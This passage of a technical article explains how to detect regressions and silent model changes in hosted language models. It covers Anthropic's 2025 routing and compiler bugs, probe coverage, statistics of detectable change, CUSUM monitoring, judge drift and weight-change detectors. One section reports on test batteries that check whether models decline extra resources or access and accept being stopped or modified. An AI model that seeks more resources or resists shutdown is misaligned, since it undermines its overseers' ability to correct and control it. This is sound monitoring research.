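The last bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic's software computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could carry out some steps in 32 bits. Steps run at different precision sometimes ranked different tokens highest, and the top token could then drop out of consideration. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different fault. A fast, approximate routine for finding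 the highest-ranked tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Its engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too.

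Neither of the two later bugs reached Bedrock or Vertex AI, and the routing error was much rarer there. So users of the same model had different experiences, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints spiked on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a load-balancing change that looked routine.

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and deployed to small canary groups. The evaluations didn't pick up the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong token in the middle of a proof may still reach the right answer, and most scorers check only the answer. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules made the problems harder to investigate, since they limit engineers' access to conversations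 users haven't reported.

### The routing error in numbers

Probes sent to the live service with ordinary routing would have had a $q$ equal to the share of misrouted requests. If the service routed each probe independently, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit would have varied enormously by date and platform:

| Requests for Sonnet 4 | Share misrouted | Runs for a 95% chance of one hit |
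|---|---|---|
| From August 5 | 0.8% | 373 |
| Worst hour, August 31 | 16% | 18 |
| Through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Below 0.0004% | More than 748,000 |

An auditor who tested Claude only through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, and would have been right about Vertex AI.

At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 100 independently routed runs have a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted run, but one is far from enough to detect the problem. Anthropic did not publish the size of the drop in quality, so this example assumes that misrouting lowered the pass rate by 20 points, from 90% to 70%. In 100 runs at the August rate, the tester would expect about ten ordinary failures and 0.16 additional ones, which would lower the score by $0.008 \times 20 = 0.16$ points. In the worst hour, the score would fall by $0.16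 \times 20 = 3.2$ points.

How many runs it takes to establish such a drop depends on the accepted risk of error. A common choice is an 80% chance of flagging a real drop of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of flagging a difference when nothing has changed. From a baseline of 90%, the usual formula for comparing two pass rates then gives these numbers:

| Where the probes land | Drop in the score | Runs needed before and after the change |
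|---|---|---|
| 0.8% on the wrong servers | 0.16 points | About 555,000 each |
| 16% on the wrong servers | 3.2 points | About 1,570 each |
| All on the wrong servers | 20 points | About 60 each |

The required number of runs grows roughly as $1/q^2$, so a region ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as many runs. A tester who can target the region needs very few runs. A tester who sampled live routing and compared total scores would not have confirmed the fault in the first three weeks of August with any realistic probe set.

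The same arithmetic may explain why a canary release didn't stop the routing error, although Anthropic doesn't give a reason. If 0.8% of the canary group's requests went to the wrong servers, the group's average quality would have fallen by the same 0.16 points. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a canary release could miss it if the small group of test servers carried a different load from the rest of the fleet.

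Sticky routing breaks the independence assumption behind the 55%. If a test script sends all 100 runs in one session and the router keeps each session on one server, the script in effect makes a single draw, with a 0.8% chance that every run hits the wrong server; otherwise none does. Ten sessions of ten runs would have an 8% chance of at least one hit. A tester can partly restore independence by opening new sessions and spreading runs over different accounts, regions and times of day.

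Stickiness also concentrates the harm. The drop of 0.16 points is small because it is averaged over all users, including those on the right servers, who would have noticed nothing. Someone whose whole afternoon of work went to the wrong servers would have experienced the full 20-point drop.

Anthropic's remedies affect different terms of the formula. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the true production systems, which raises $q$ for routing errors because these can't occur on a test server that bypasses the production router. It also developed evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations, which increases the measured $d$. A new deployment test checks for unexpected characters. Thai script should almost never appear in an answer to an English question, so the baseline failure rate is close to zero and a single hit is strong evidence of a fault.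 For the compiler bug, Anthropic removed the cause by switching to an exact routine and standardizing some operations on 32-bit precision, which made the system slightly slower. It also plans better tools for investigating user feedback, which had helped to isolate the bugs when the evaluations hadn't.

Some engineers thought this relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which run one component in isolation and compare its output with a known result. The criticism is fair, because every run of a unit test for the token-ranking routine would exercise that routine. The test would still have needed the right batch sizes and configurations to catch this bug, which also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine. Philipp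 Schmid of Google DeepMind questioned whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms justified the effect on development speed and customers' experience. Each additional platform also increases the number of combinations to test.

### Covering combinations of settings

The routing error caused problems when it sent short requests to servers meant for long ones. Many software faults depend on such a combination, and testers of ordinary software have a standard way to cover combinations with few tests.

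Suppose a provider runs three types of hardware, two pools of servers (for short and long contexts), four levels of reasoning effort and two versions of the system prompt. That makes $3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 48$ possible configurations. A pairwise design is a smaller selection in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. It needs at least 12 configurations here, because there are 12 pairs of hardware and effort and each configuration contains only one of them. Twelve are also enough:

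| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Short pool, old prompt | Long pool, old prompt | Short pool, new prompt | Long pool, new prompt |
| GPU | Long pool, new prompt | Short pool, new prompt | Long pool, old prompt | Short pool, old prompt |
| TPU | Long pool, old prompt | Short pool, old prompt | Long pool, new prompt | Short pool, new prompt |

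Two of this design's configurations run TPUs in the long pool, so both would reach a TPU fault that occurs in that pool at every effort level. The design would miss a fault that occurs there only at medium effort, because its one TPU configuration at medium effort uses the short pool. The full set of 48 configurations contains 76 combinations of three values. The 12 configurations in the table cover 48 of those combinations, and covering all 76 takes 24 configurations.

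The reduction is much larger for bigger systems. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an Android phone with 172,800 possible configurations. A pairwise design needs 29 of them, and one that covers every combination of three values needs 137. For settings with $v$ values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, where $n$ is the number of settings and $t$ is the size of the combinations to cover. The number of tests therefore rises slowly as settings are added but steeply as the combinations get larger.

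How much a pairwise design misses depends on how many conditions a typical fault requires. NIST researchers began to study this in 1999 by working through failure reports and counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure. The guide collects their figures:

| Software | Triggered by one value | By two or fewer | By three or fewer | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
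| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| Network security software | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 5 |

The last row comes from faults that researchers planted in the software, while the faults in the other rows occurred naturally. Pairwise testing would have caught almost everything in the medical devices but only about half the planted faults. The medical figure may overstate how well the method works because, as *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) notes, only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes one medical-device fault that pairwise testing would probably miss. It occurred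 only when a dose was administered on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time had not changed and the battery was charged.

These figures come from conventional software, where a fault usually causes the same failure under the same conditions. They don't apply unchanged to language models, which also fail by chance.

Studies in this literature normally run each configuration once, but a single run gives little information about a system that passes 90% of the time, so each configuration needs many runs.

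A team that needs 1,200 runs anyway can spread them over the 12 configurations of a pairwise design or over all 48. Either way, a sixth of the runs land on any given pair of hardware and pool, so the team is equally likely to detect a fault in that pair. Using all 48 also puts 50 runs on every combination of hardware, pool and effort, while the pairwise design leaves out half of those combinations. The pairwise design is worth using when each configuration takes a lot of work to set up, such as reserving a server. When a setting is just a field in the request, it makes more sense to vary it at random from run to run.

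Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and a conversation is such a sequence. All 48 configurations would have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of idling, unless someone had thought to list idle time as a setting. The tester must also be able to control the settings. An outside auditor can choose the effort level and the prompt, but not the hardware or the pool, which the provider's router assigns.

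A probe set can also miss faults if it leaves out combinations that shouldn't occur. Kuhn and colleagues advise testers to tell the design software which combinations are impossible, such as Internet Explorer on Linux, so that it can rearrange the remaining tests without losing any valid pair. This is sensible for browsers, but a provider following the same advice in 2025 might well have excluded short requests on long-context servers, because the router was supposed to keep them apart. A few probes for combinations that the router should prevent would add little work and could reveal when it fails.

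A team can keep its existing probe set and count the combinations it misses. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* notes that any set of tests covers some proportion of the possible combinations, and *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes the untested proportion as a guide to the remaining risk. In the 12-configuration design, 28 of the 76 three-value combinations (37%) are untested. That figure helps find gaps, but it is not a probability of failure or a share of traffic. An untested combination might account for a third of all requests or for none.

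### What an average hides

Even when probes cover the affected region, averaging their results with the rest can hide the change. Suppose a probe set has ten categories of equal size, each with a 90% pass rate, and an update lowers one of them to 70%. The overall pass rate falls by only 2 points. If the update also raises the other nine categories by about 2.2 points each, the overall rate stays at 90%.

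The flat overall score in Kaplan's preliminary run hid two shifts in this way. *CASPER* (2026), which presents a method for regression testing of language-model systems, takes up an earlier proposal to track changes by "slice", a group of related test cases, because a single case is too noisy to judge by itself and the total is too coarse. A slice is most useful if the model performs about equally well on everything in it, since mixing affected and unaffected cases hides the change, as it does in the total.

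Slicing also reduces the number of runs needed. Detecting the 2-point drop in the total, with the same error risks as before, takes about 3,840 runs on each side of the change. Detecting the 20-point drop within its category takes about 60 runs on each side, or 600 for all ten categories. But more comparisons mean more false alarms. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one is 40%. Lowering the chance for each category to 0.5% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but raises the requirement to 100 runs per category. The total is then 1,000 runs on each side, about a quarter of 3,840.

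For Anthropic's routing error, the useful way to slice probe results was by the server that answered. Slicing by subject would not have exposed the error, because a misrouted request could be about anything. If a provider logs the server pool for each probe, it can compare the runs from the wrong pool with all the others. With the 20-point drop assumed above, it would need about 60 misrouted runs, which means about 7,500 runs in total at a misrouting rate of 0.8%. Without the log, detecting the same fault takes about 555,000 runs on each side.

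## Telling a real change from noise

Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave the same 150 school maths problems to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ten times in a single day without changing anything. Every run used temperature 0.7 and the same host. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. A team that treats any gap of 3 points as a regression would have raised a false alarm for 10 of the 45 pairs of runs. A statistical test that compared the runs problem by problem flagged none of the pairs.

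The 3-point rule fails here because it doesn't account for how much the score moves by chance. A sounder procedure is to run a null test first, then pair the answers to each question, compute a standard error and work out the smallest change the test could detect before setting the alarm.

### Measuring the noise first

In a null test, a team runs the unchanged system at least twice on the full probe set and treats the second run as if it came from a new version. The standard error of a difference is the typical size of that difference when only chance is at work. Arnob's figures imply a standard error of about 2.9 points between two single runs. Chance alone produces a difference larger than one standard error about a third of the time, so an alarm set at 3 points was bound to go off often even when nothing had changed.

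A null test can also expose a fault in the test itself. An earlier paper by Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), compares an ordinary model with one that uses speculative decoding. A small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them, under a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The true difference between the two is therefore zero, apart from rounding. The comparison still showed differences during development, and Kaplan traced them to two defects in his own software that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality.

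Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise between runs, but it can increase the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't average away. In Arnob's test, it narrowed the range over five runs to 0.67 points, though the answer to one problem still changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind much current practice, advises against it unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest. It turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into 100%, and a 40% chance into zero. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, this triples the variance between questions.

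### Pairing answers and clustering paraphrases

Some questions are harder than others for almost every version of a system. If a tester compares only the two overall scores, this spread in difficulty counts as noise. Subtracting the old score from the new one on each question, which is called pairing, removes most of this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

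Answers to different wordings of one question tend to be correlated, which is why Kaplan counted the six paraphrases of each drift question as one. To do the same, a tester averages within each question first. Let $d_c$ be the change in the average score on question $c$, taken over all its wordings and repeats, and let $C$ be the number of questions. When every question has the same number of wordings, Miller's formula for clustered data reduces to

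$$\bar d = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c d_c \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\sum_c (d_c - \bar d)^2}$$

Suppose scores on 30 questions fall by an average of 4 points, and the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 11 points. The standard error is $11/\sqrt{30}$, or 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −7.9 to −0.1. This narrowly excludes zero, so the fall is just statistically significant.

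Ignoring the clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that accounting for them tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### The smallest detectable change

The **minimum detectable change** is the smallest true change that a test would flag with a stated probability, usually 80%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test flags measured changes larger than 1.96 standard errors. It would flag a true change of that size only half the time, because chance lowers the measured value as often as it raises it. To be flagged 80% of the time, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. For the 30 questions above, that is 5.6 points.

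Miller's formula shows what a tester can do to lower it:

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent questions, $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question from the old and new versions, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between repeated answers to one question. The term $\omega^2$ measures how unevenly the true change falls across questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeats don't reduce $\omega^2$, so getting below about 6.6 points would require more questions.

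The formula needs $\omega^2$ if the tester wants to make a claim about users' requests in general, because that claim has to allow for the choice of questions. To find out whether the system has changed on these exact questions, the tester has to allow only for the randomness of the answers, as Wang points out, and enough repeats will do that. Arnob calculates that one run of the 150 problems can reliably detect a change of 8.15 points, and that 500 problems with ten repeats each could detect one of 1.4. Those figures come from comparing a system with itself, so $\omega^2$ is zero. The effect of a real update that helps on some problems and hurts on others would be harder to measure.

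A small yes-or-no test can detect a change only if the two versions get different results on enough questions. Questions where the results match give no evidence about which version is better. If nothing has changed, the probability that five differences all favour the same version is $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.25%. For six differences it is about 3%, so six is the minimum for significance at the 5% level. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a set of 60 tasks, where six tasks are 10 percentage points. A true gain of 5 points would reach significance about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

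A team can estimate all this before it spends anything on a full run. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give an upper limit that needs only the share of questions, $\rho$, on which the two versions disagree:

$$\delta \le 2.8\sqrt{\rho/n}$$

With 400 questions and a disagreement rate $\rho$ of 10%, the minimum detectable change is at most 4.4 percentage points. The null test gives a first guess at $\rho$, because two runs of the same system also disagree on some questions.

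Where to set the alarm line depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed changes. If every alarm stops a release, a team may prefer a 1% false-alarm rate, which moves the line to 2.58 standard errors and raises the minimum detectable change from 2.8 to 3.4 standard errors. Alternatively, the team can keep the 5% line but require a second, independent run to cross it too, which cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.25% or less. A change of exactly the minimum detectable size is then detected in both runs only 64% of the time.

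### A measured example

Kaplan's work on disposition drift is unusual in reporting its own precision. It uses three batteries of questions. Two each contain 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 probes. One of these tests whether a model declines to expand its own resources or access, and the other tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third battery has 35 single questions from a public set of harmful requests. Every configuration answers every probe twice, and comparing its two sets of answers provides a null test for that configuration.

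Across 40 configurations, the differences between the two samples on the resources battery averaged 0.6 points and were typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero once on the battery about being stopped and never on the one about harmful requests. This is good evidence that the error bars are about the right width for runs made together.

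Kaplan also found that the judge model accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability, and the tested models' own randomness for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision, but making the judge more consistent would hardly help. In his data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so treating all 180 probes as independent could have understated the standard error by a factor of 1.7.

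The minimum detectable change varied widely. These are typical values from comparisons that showed little or no drift, in percentage points:

| Model | Declines extra resources | Accepts being stopped | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The harmful-request battery is coarse because it has only 35 questions and no paraphrases. It would not reliably detect a fall in the refusal rate from 87% to 75%. For any battery, halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions. Changes in very rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan estimates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

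Kaplan's most useful finding for anyone who monitors a live service may be an accidental one. Some runs used different rented servers, and the unmodified Qwen's score differed by up to about 3 points between them. In one case it scored 2.8 points lower on the later server, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. The gap almost vanished when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so it may have come partly from how the judge handled unclear answers. Still, a null test run twice in a row on one server could not have revealed the gap.

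Kaplan advises running everything on the same server. Someone who tests a commercial service can't choose the server, so the null test should be spread over days, accounts and times in the same way as the later monitoring. If scores vary more from day to day than the formula predicts, the tester should use the observed variation. Asking more questions won't reduce this day-to-day variation, because it affects every question asked on a given day.

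### How much change a clean result leaves possible

A test may find no significant change because the system is stable or because the measurements are too noisy to reveal one. An **equivalence bound** helps distinguish these cases by showing how large a change the test could have missed. The tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the change and takes the smallest range centred on zero that contains it. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one to rule out a larger rise and one to rule out a larger fall, each with a 5% risk of error.

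Two of Kaplan's results are not statistically significant, but one leaves room for a much larger fall than the other. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on data that was 75% harmful scored 1.2 points lower than a copy trained only on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound on the fall is 2.9 points. Llama trained on correct advice scored 2.2 points below the unmodified model, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2, so a fall of 8.6 points remains possible. Even the tighter bound doesn't account for the 3-point variation between servers, and it holds only with reasoning on.

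A team that wants to claim two versions are equivalent should decide before measuring how large a change it would tolerate. In the earlier paper on cheaper ways of running models, Kaplan set a margin in advance of 0.3 on a seven-point quality scale. A version stored at 4-bit precision stayed within the margin, but one at 3-bit precision did not. In the drift study he used ±5 points as a reference but did not fix it before the measurements, so it is a weaker pass mark.

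The public argument over whether AI companies quietly degrade their models rarely involves this kind of testing. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes an exception, one developer's open-source project called LiveNerf. It began on September 24, about two and a half days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The developer tried 2,336 questions from public science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests, four times each. About 97% were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and the developer chose a fixed panel of 78 from the rest. LiveNerf has run that panel every day since through a fixed version of Claude Code.

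| Days | Accuracy | Change from baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58.4% | Baseline | |
| 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points | 1.8 points |

Neither later window met the threshold the developer had set in advance for declaring a change. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the minimum detectable change is $2.8 \times 1.8$, or about 5 points. NinjaHawk gives 6.6, and most of the difference comes from the project's requirement of 99% confidence before it declares a change. For the last window, the 90% interval runs from about −4.5 to +1.5, so the data are still compatible with a fall of up to about 4.5 points on this panel.

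A five-point drop on the panel does not mean a five-point drop for users, because the panel consists of borderline questions. The same shift in log-odds would lower the pass rate by only about 1 point on questions with a 95% pass rate. Ten-day averages, however, hide short faults. A two-day fault that reduced the pass rate by 20 points would lower the window's average by 4 points and probably go unnoticed.

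LiveNerf also tested the panel on known changes, and accuracy did not clearly show them. Switching from high to low reasoning effort reduced accuracy by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is not significant even at the ordinary 5% threshold. Substituting the older Opus 5 lowered it by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3. These trials used fewer answers than the daily windows do. Output tokens showed a much clearer change, falling 62% at low effort.

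An audit of 80 questions, including two that the developer later excluded, then found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous. Screening for questions with mixed results probably selected for these, since a badly keyed question also produces mixed results. The developer reasonably left the panel of 78 unchanged, because removing questions midway would have changed the measurement. The logs are public, but nobody appears to have repeated the work independently. The results are decent evidence against a large, lasting drop in this model's accuracy on hard exam questions, but they don't rule out smaller declines or declines in anything the panel doesn't test, such as long coding sessions.

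### Testing every day

False alarms add up over days as they do over categories. If a team runs 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level on an unchanged system, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms for a common type of dashboard, which recomputes a rolling average and tests it again whenever a new score arrives. The dashboard raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed.

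The simplest correction is again to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 30 tests, this raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors and the minimum detectable change from 2.8 to 4.0. The correction limits false alarms but is insensitive, because each day's test ignores the evidence from earlier days. It also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which is rarely possible for a service with no planned end date.

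Comparing each week's score only with the previous week's causes the opposite problem. Suppose a system loses half a point a week, and each weekly score has a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two neighbouring weeks then has a standard error of 1.4 points, much larger than the expected fall of 0.5. Each weekly test has a 6.4% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% chance if nothing had changed. After 12 weeks the system has lost 6 points, perhaps without an alarm. Comparing week 12 with the starting week would flag the loss 99% of the time. Teams that compare each release only with the one before it run the same risk.

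A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) keeps the original baseline and also adds up small losses. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. In a version that looks for falls, it works like this:

1. Run the frozen probe set for a period in which the system seems stable. Record the mean score $\mu_0$ and how much the weekly scores vary.
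2. Choose the smallest lasting fall worth catching, and set the allowance $k$ to half of it.
3. Start a running total at zero. Each week, add the amount by which the score $x_t$ fell short of the baseline, subtract the allowance, and never let the total go below zero: $S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \mu_0 - x_t - k)$.
4. Raise an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.
5. After an alarm, look back to the last week in which the total was zero. The change probably began soon after it.

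With an allowance of 0.5 points and a threshold of 4, the slow decline above would look like this if the scores followed it exactly:

| Week | Points below baseline | Fall since previous week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fifth week, when the system has lost 2.5 points. Real scores would scatter around these values, so the alarm could come a week or two earlier or later.

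The threshold determines how often the chart raises false alarms. For independent, normally distributed weekly scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, these settings produce a false alarm about every 336 weeks on average, provided the baseline is known exactly. If the baseline estimate is half a point too high, the average drops to roughly 27 weeks. A baseline estimated from four weeks of data has a standard error of half a point, so errors of that size are common, and using too short a baseline period is probably the easiest way to make the method unreliable.

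Calibrating the threshold on data is therefore better than copying it from a textbook. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms on stable data below a set limit, and never uses drifting data to choose it. In the smaller trial of *KAISEN* (2026), a study of medical risk models, raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations lengthened the average detection delay from 1.25 to 5.25 time windows, while the number of detected changes stayed at four out of six. The paper recommends no default because the right threshold depends on a false-alarm rate that each operator has to choose in advance.

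Alternatively, an always-valid test lets a tester look at the results as often as desired. It resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each new score, decides how much to bet that it will be below the baseline. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair on average, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, whereas a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. However, the stake can shrink during a long period without change, which delays the alarm if a change comes later.

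### When the judge changes

All these calculations assume that the scoring stays the same, but a provider can update a hosted judge at any time. A null test doesn't check for such updates, because the same judge scores both samples at about the same time.

A tester who has stored the old answers can give them to today's judge and split the observed change into two parts:

$$\text{observed change} = \underbrace{(\text{new answers} - \text{old answers})}_{\text{both scored by today's judge}} + \underbrace{(\text{today's score} - \text{original score})}_{\text{both for the old answers}}$$

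Suppose the pass rate was 82% in January and is 77% now. If today's judge passes only 78% of the January answers, four of the five lost points come from the judge and one from the system. This comparison is precise even with few answers because the text is identical both times, which removes the randomness of the tested model, the largest source of noise in Kaplan's data. It works less well if today's judge has become stricter about a fault that only the new answers contain. The best protection is to read a sample of the new answers.

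Li turned the idea into a continuous monitor. At regular intervals, the judge rescores answers from a fixed set with human ratings, and an always-valid test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. A change in the product can't affect these answers, so a shift in the gap must come from the judge. Li tried this on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items each, built from real ratings of chat answers. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash raised scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The monitor detected the replacement in all 60 streams when it had 200 rated answers and sent one to the judge after every fifth item, but in only four streams when it had 50 rated answers and sent one after every 20 items.

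A more lenient judge like this one can mask a real decline, while a stricter one produces false reports of decline. Li created a stricter judge by changing its instructions, for example to choose the lower score when in doubt. If the product monitor then raises an alarm before the judge monitor does, the team may roll back a healthy system. Li's rule therefore waits for another 300 items before attributing a change to the product, and its attribution was correct in 110 of 120 streams. With too few rated answers, it attributed the change to the product in most cases, including 48 of 60 streams in a test with an artificially harsher judge.

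Li also compared the always-valid test with a chart closely related to CUSUM and calibrated on stable data. Both kept false alarms below 10%, but the always-valid test caught the switch to the lenient judge in 97% of streams, and the chart caught it in only 8%. On a second dataset, made up of text summaries, the figures were 83% and 40%. The ranking may not carry over to other monitors, because the comparison comes from a single-author preprint and one of the two methods is Li's own.

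A team sometimes has to change judges because the provider retires the old one. In his earlier paper, Kaplan had Claude Opus 5 rescore some of the answers that Claude Sonnet 5 had rated. The two judges ranked the tested versions in the same order, but Opus rated the answers 0.36 points lower on average. Kaplan had set 0.3 points as the largest tolerable loss of quality, so switching judges between the old version and the new one could have made an unchanged system appear to fail.

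## Detecting that the model has changed, and finding the cause

A change to a model's weights is easier to detect than most of the changes described so far, because it usually shifts the token probabilities a little on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the update. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all of them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then asked it to continue snippets of Wikipedia articles. Their test distinguished the new model's continuations from the old one's more than half the time after just one pass of training on the code.

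Such a change affects almost every prompt, so $q$ is close to 1 whatever the tester asks. A **change detector** uses this to test whether a model's output distribution has changed, but it doesn't show whether behaviour has become better or worse. It can run on a prompt as short as one letter, and it needs no answer key or judge.

### Comparing samples of answers

Gao and colleagues gave the problem its standard form, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. One set comes from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint (a model as served by one provider) at an earlier date. The test works like this:

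1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both sources, at temperature 1.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs. The similarity $s$ of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average the similarities within each set and between the sets, and compute the distance $D = \bar s_{\text{old,old}} + \bar s_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar s_{\text{old,new}}$.
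4. Mix the two sets, split them again at random and recompute $D$, many times over. If few of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

If two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, two new answers also match at 30%, and an old and a new answer match at 27%, then $D$ is 0.06. If the model had not changed, $D$ would be close to zero.

The researchers used the test to compare five open models with versions they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern marking it as machine-made). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model, which produce very similar text.

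In the summer of 2024, researchers compared 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models with the weights that Meta had published, and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, and states that the company did not learn of the results before publication.

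The distance $D$ predicted differences in quality only moderately well. On a set of coding problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints ($R^2 = 0.392$). Two versions that both failed nearly every problem could still be far apart, for example because one wrote faulty code and the other gibberish.

### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token gives little information about the probabilities it was drawn from. Some APIs also return log probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses only the values for the first output token.

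1. Send the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, requesting one token and its log probabilities each time.
2. If a token appears in some responses' lists but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest value in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. This smooths out the fluctuations caused by batching and different chips.
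4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens: $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\bar a_i^{\text{new}} - \bar a_i^{\text{old}}|$.
5. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as the observed value.

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.90 to −1.70, $S$ is 0.16. Whether 0.16 is large depends on how much the values normally fluctuate, which the shuffling takes into account. The choice of prompt hardly matters, since prompts of up to 33 tokens were only about one percentage point better at detecting changes than a single letter.

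### Border inputs

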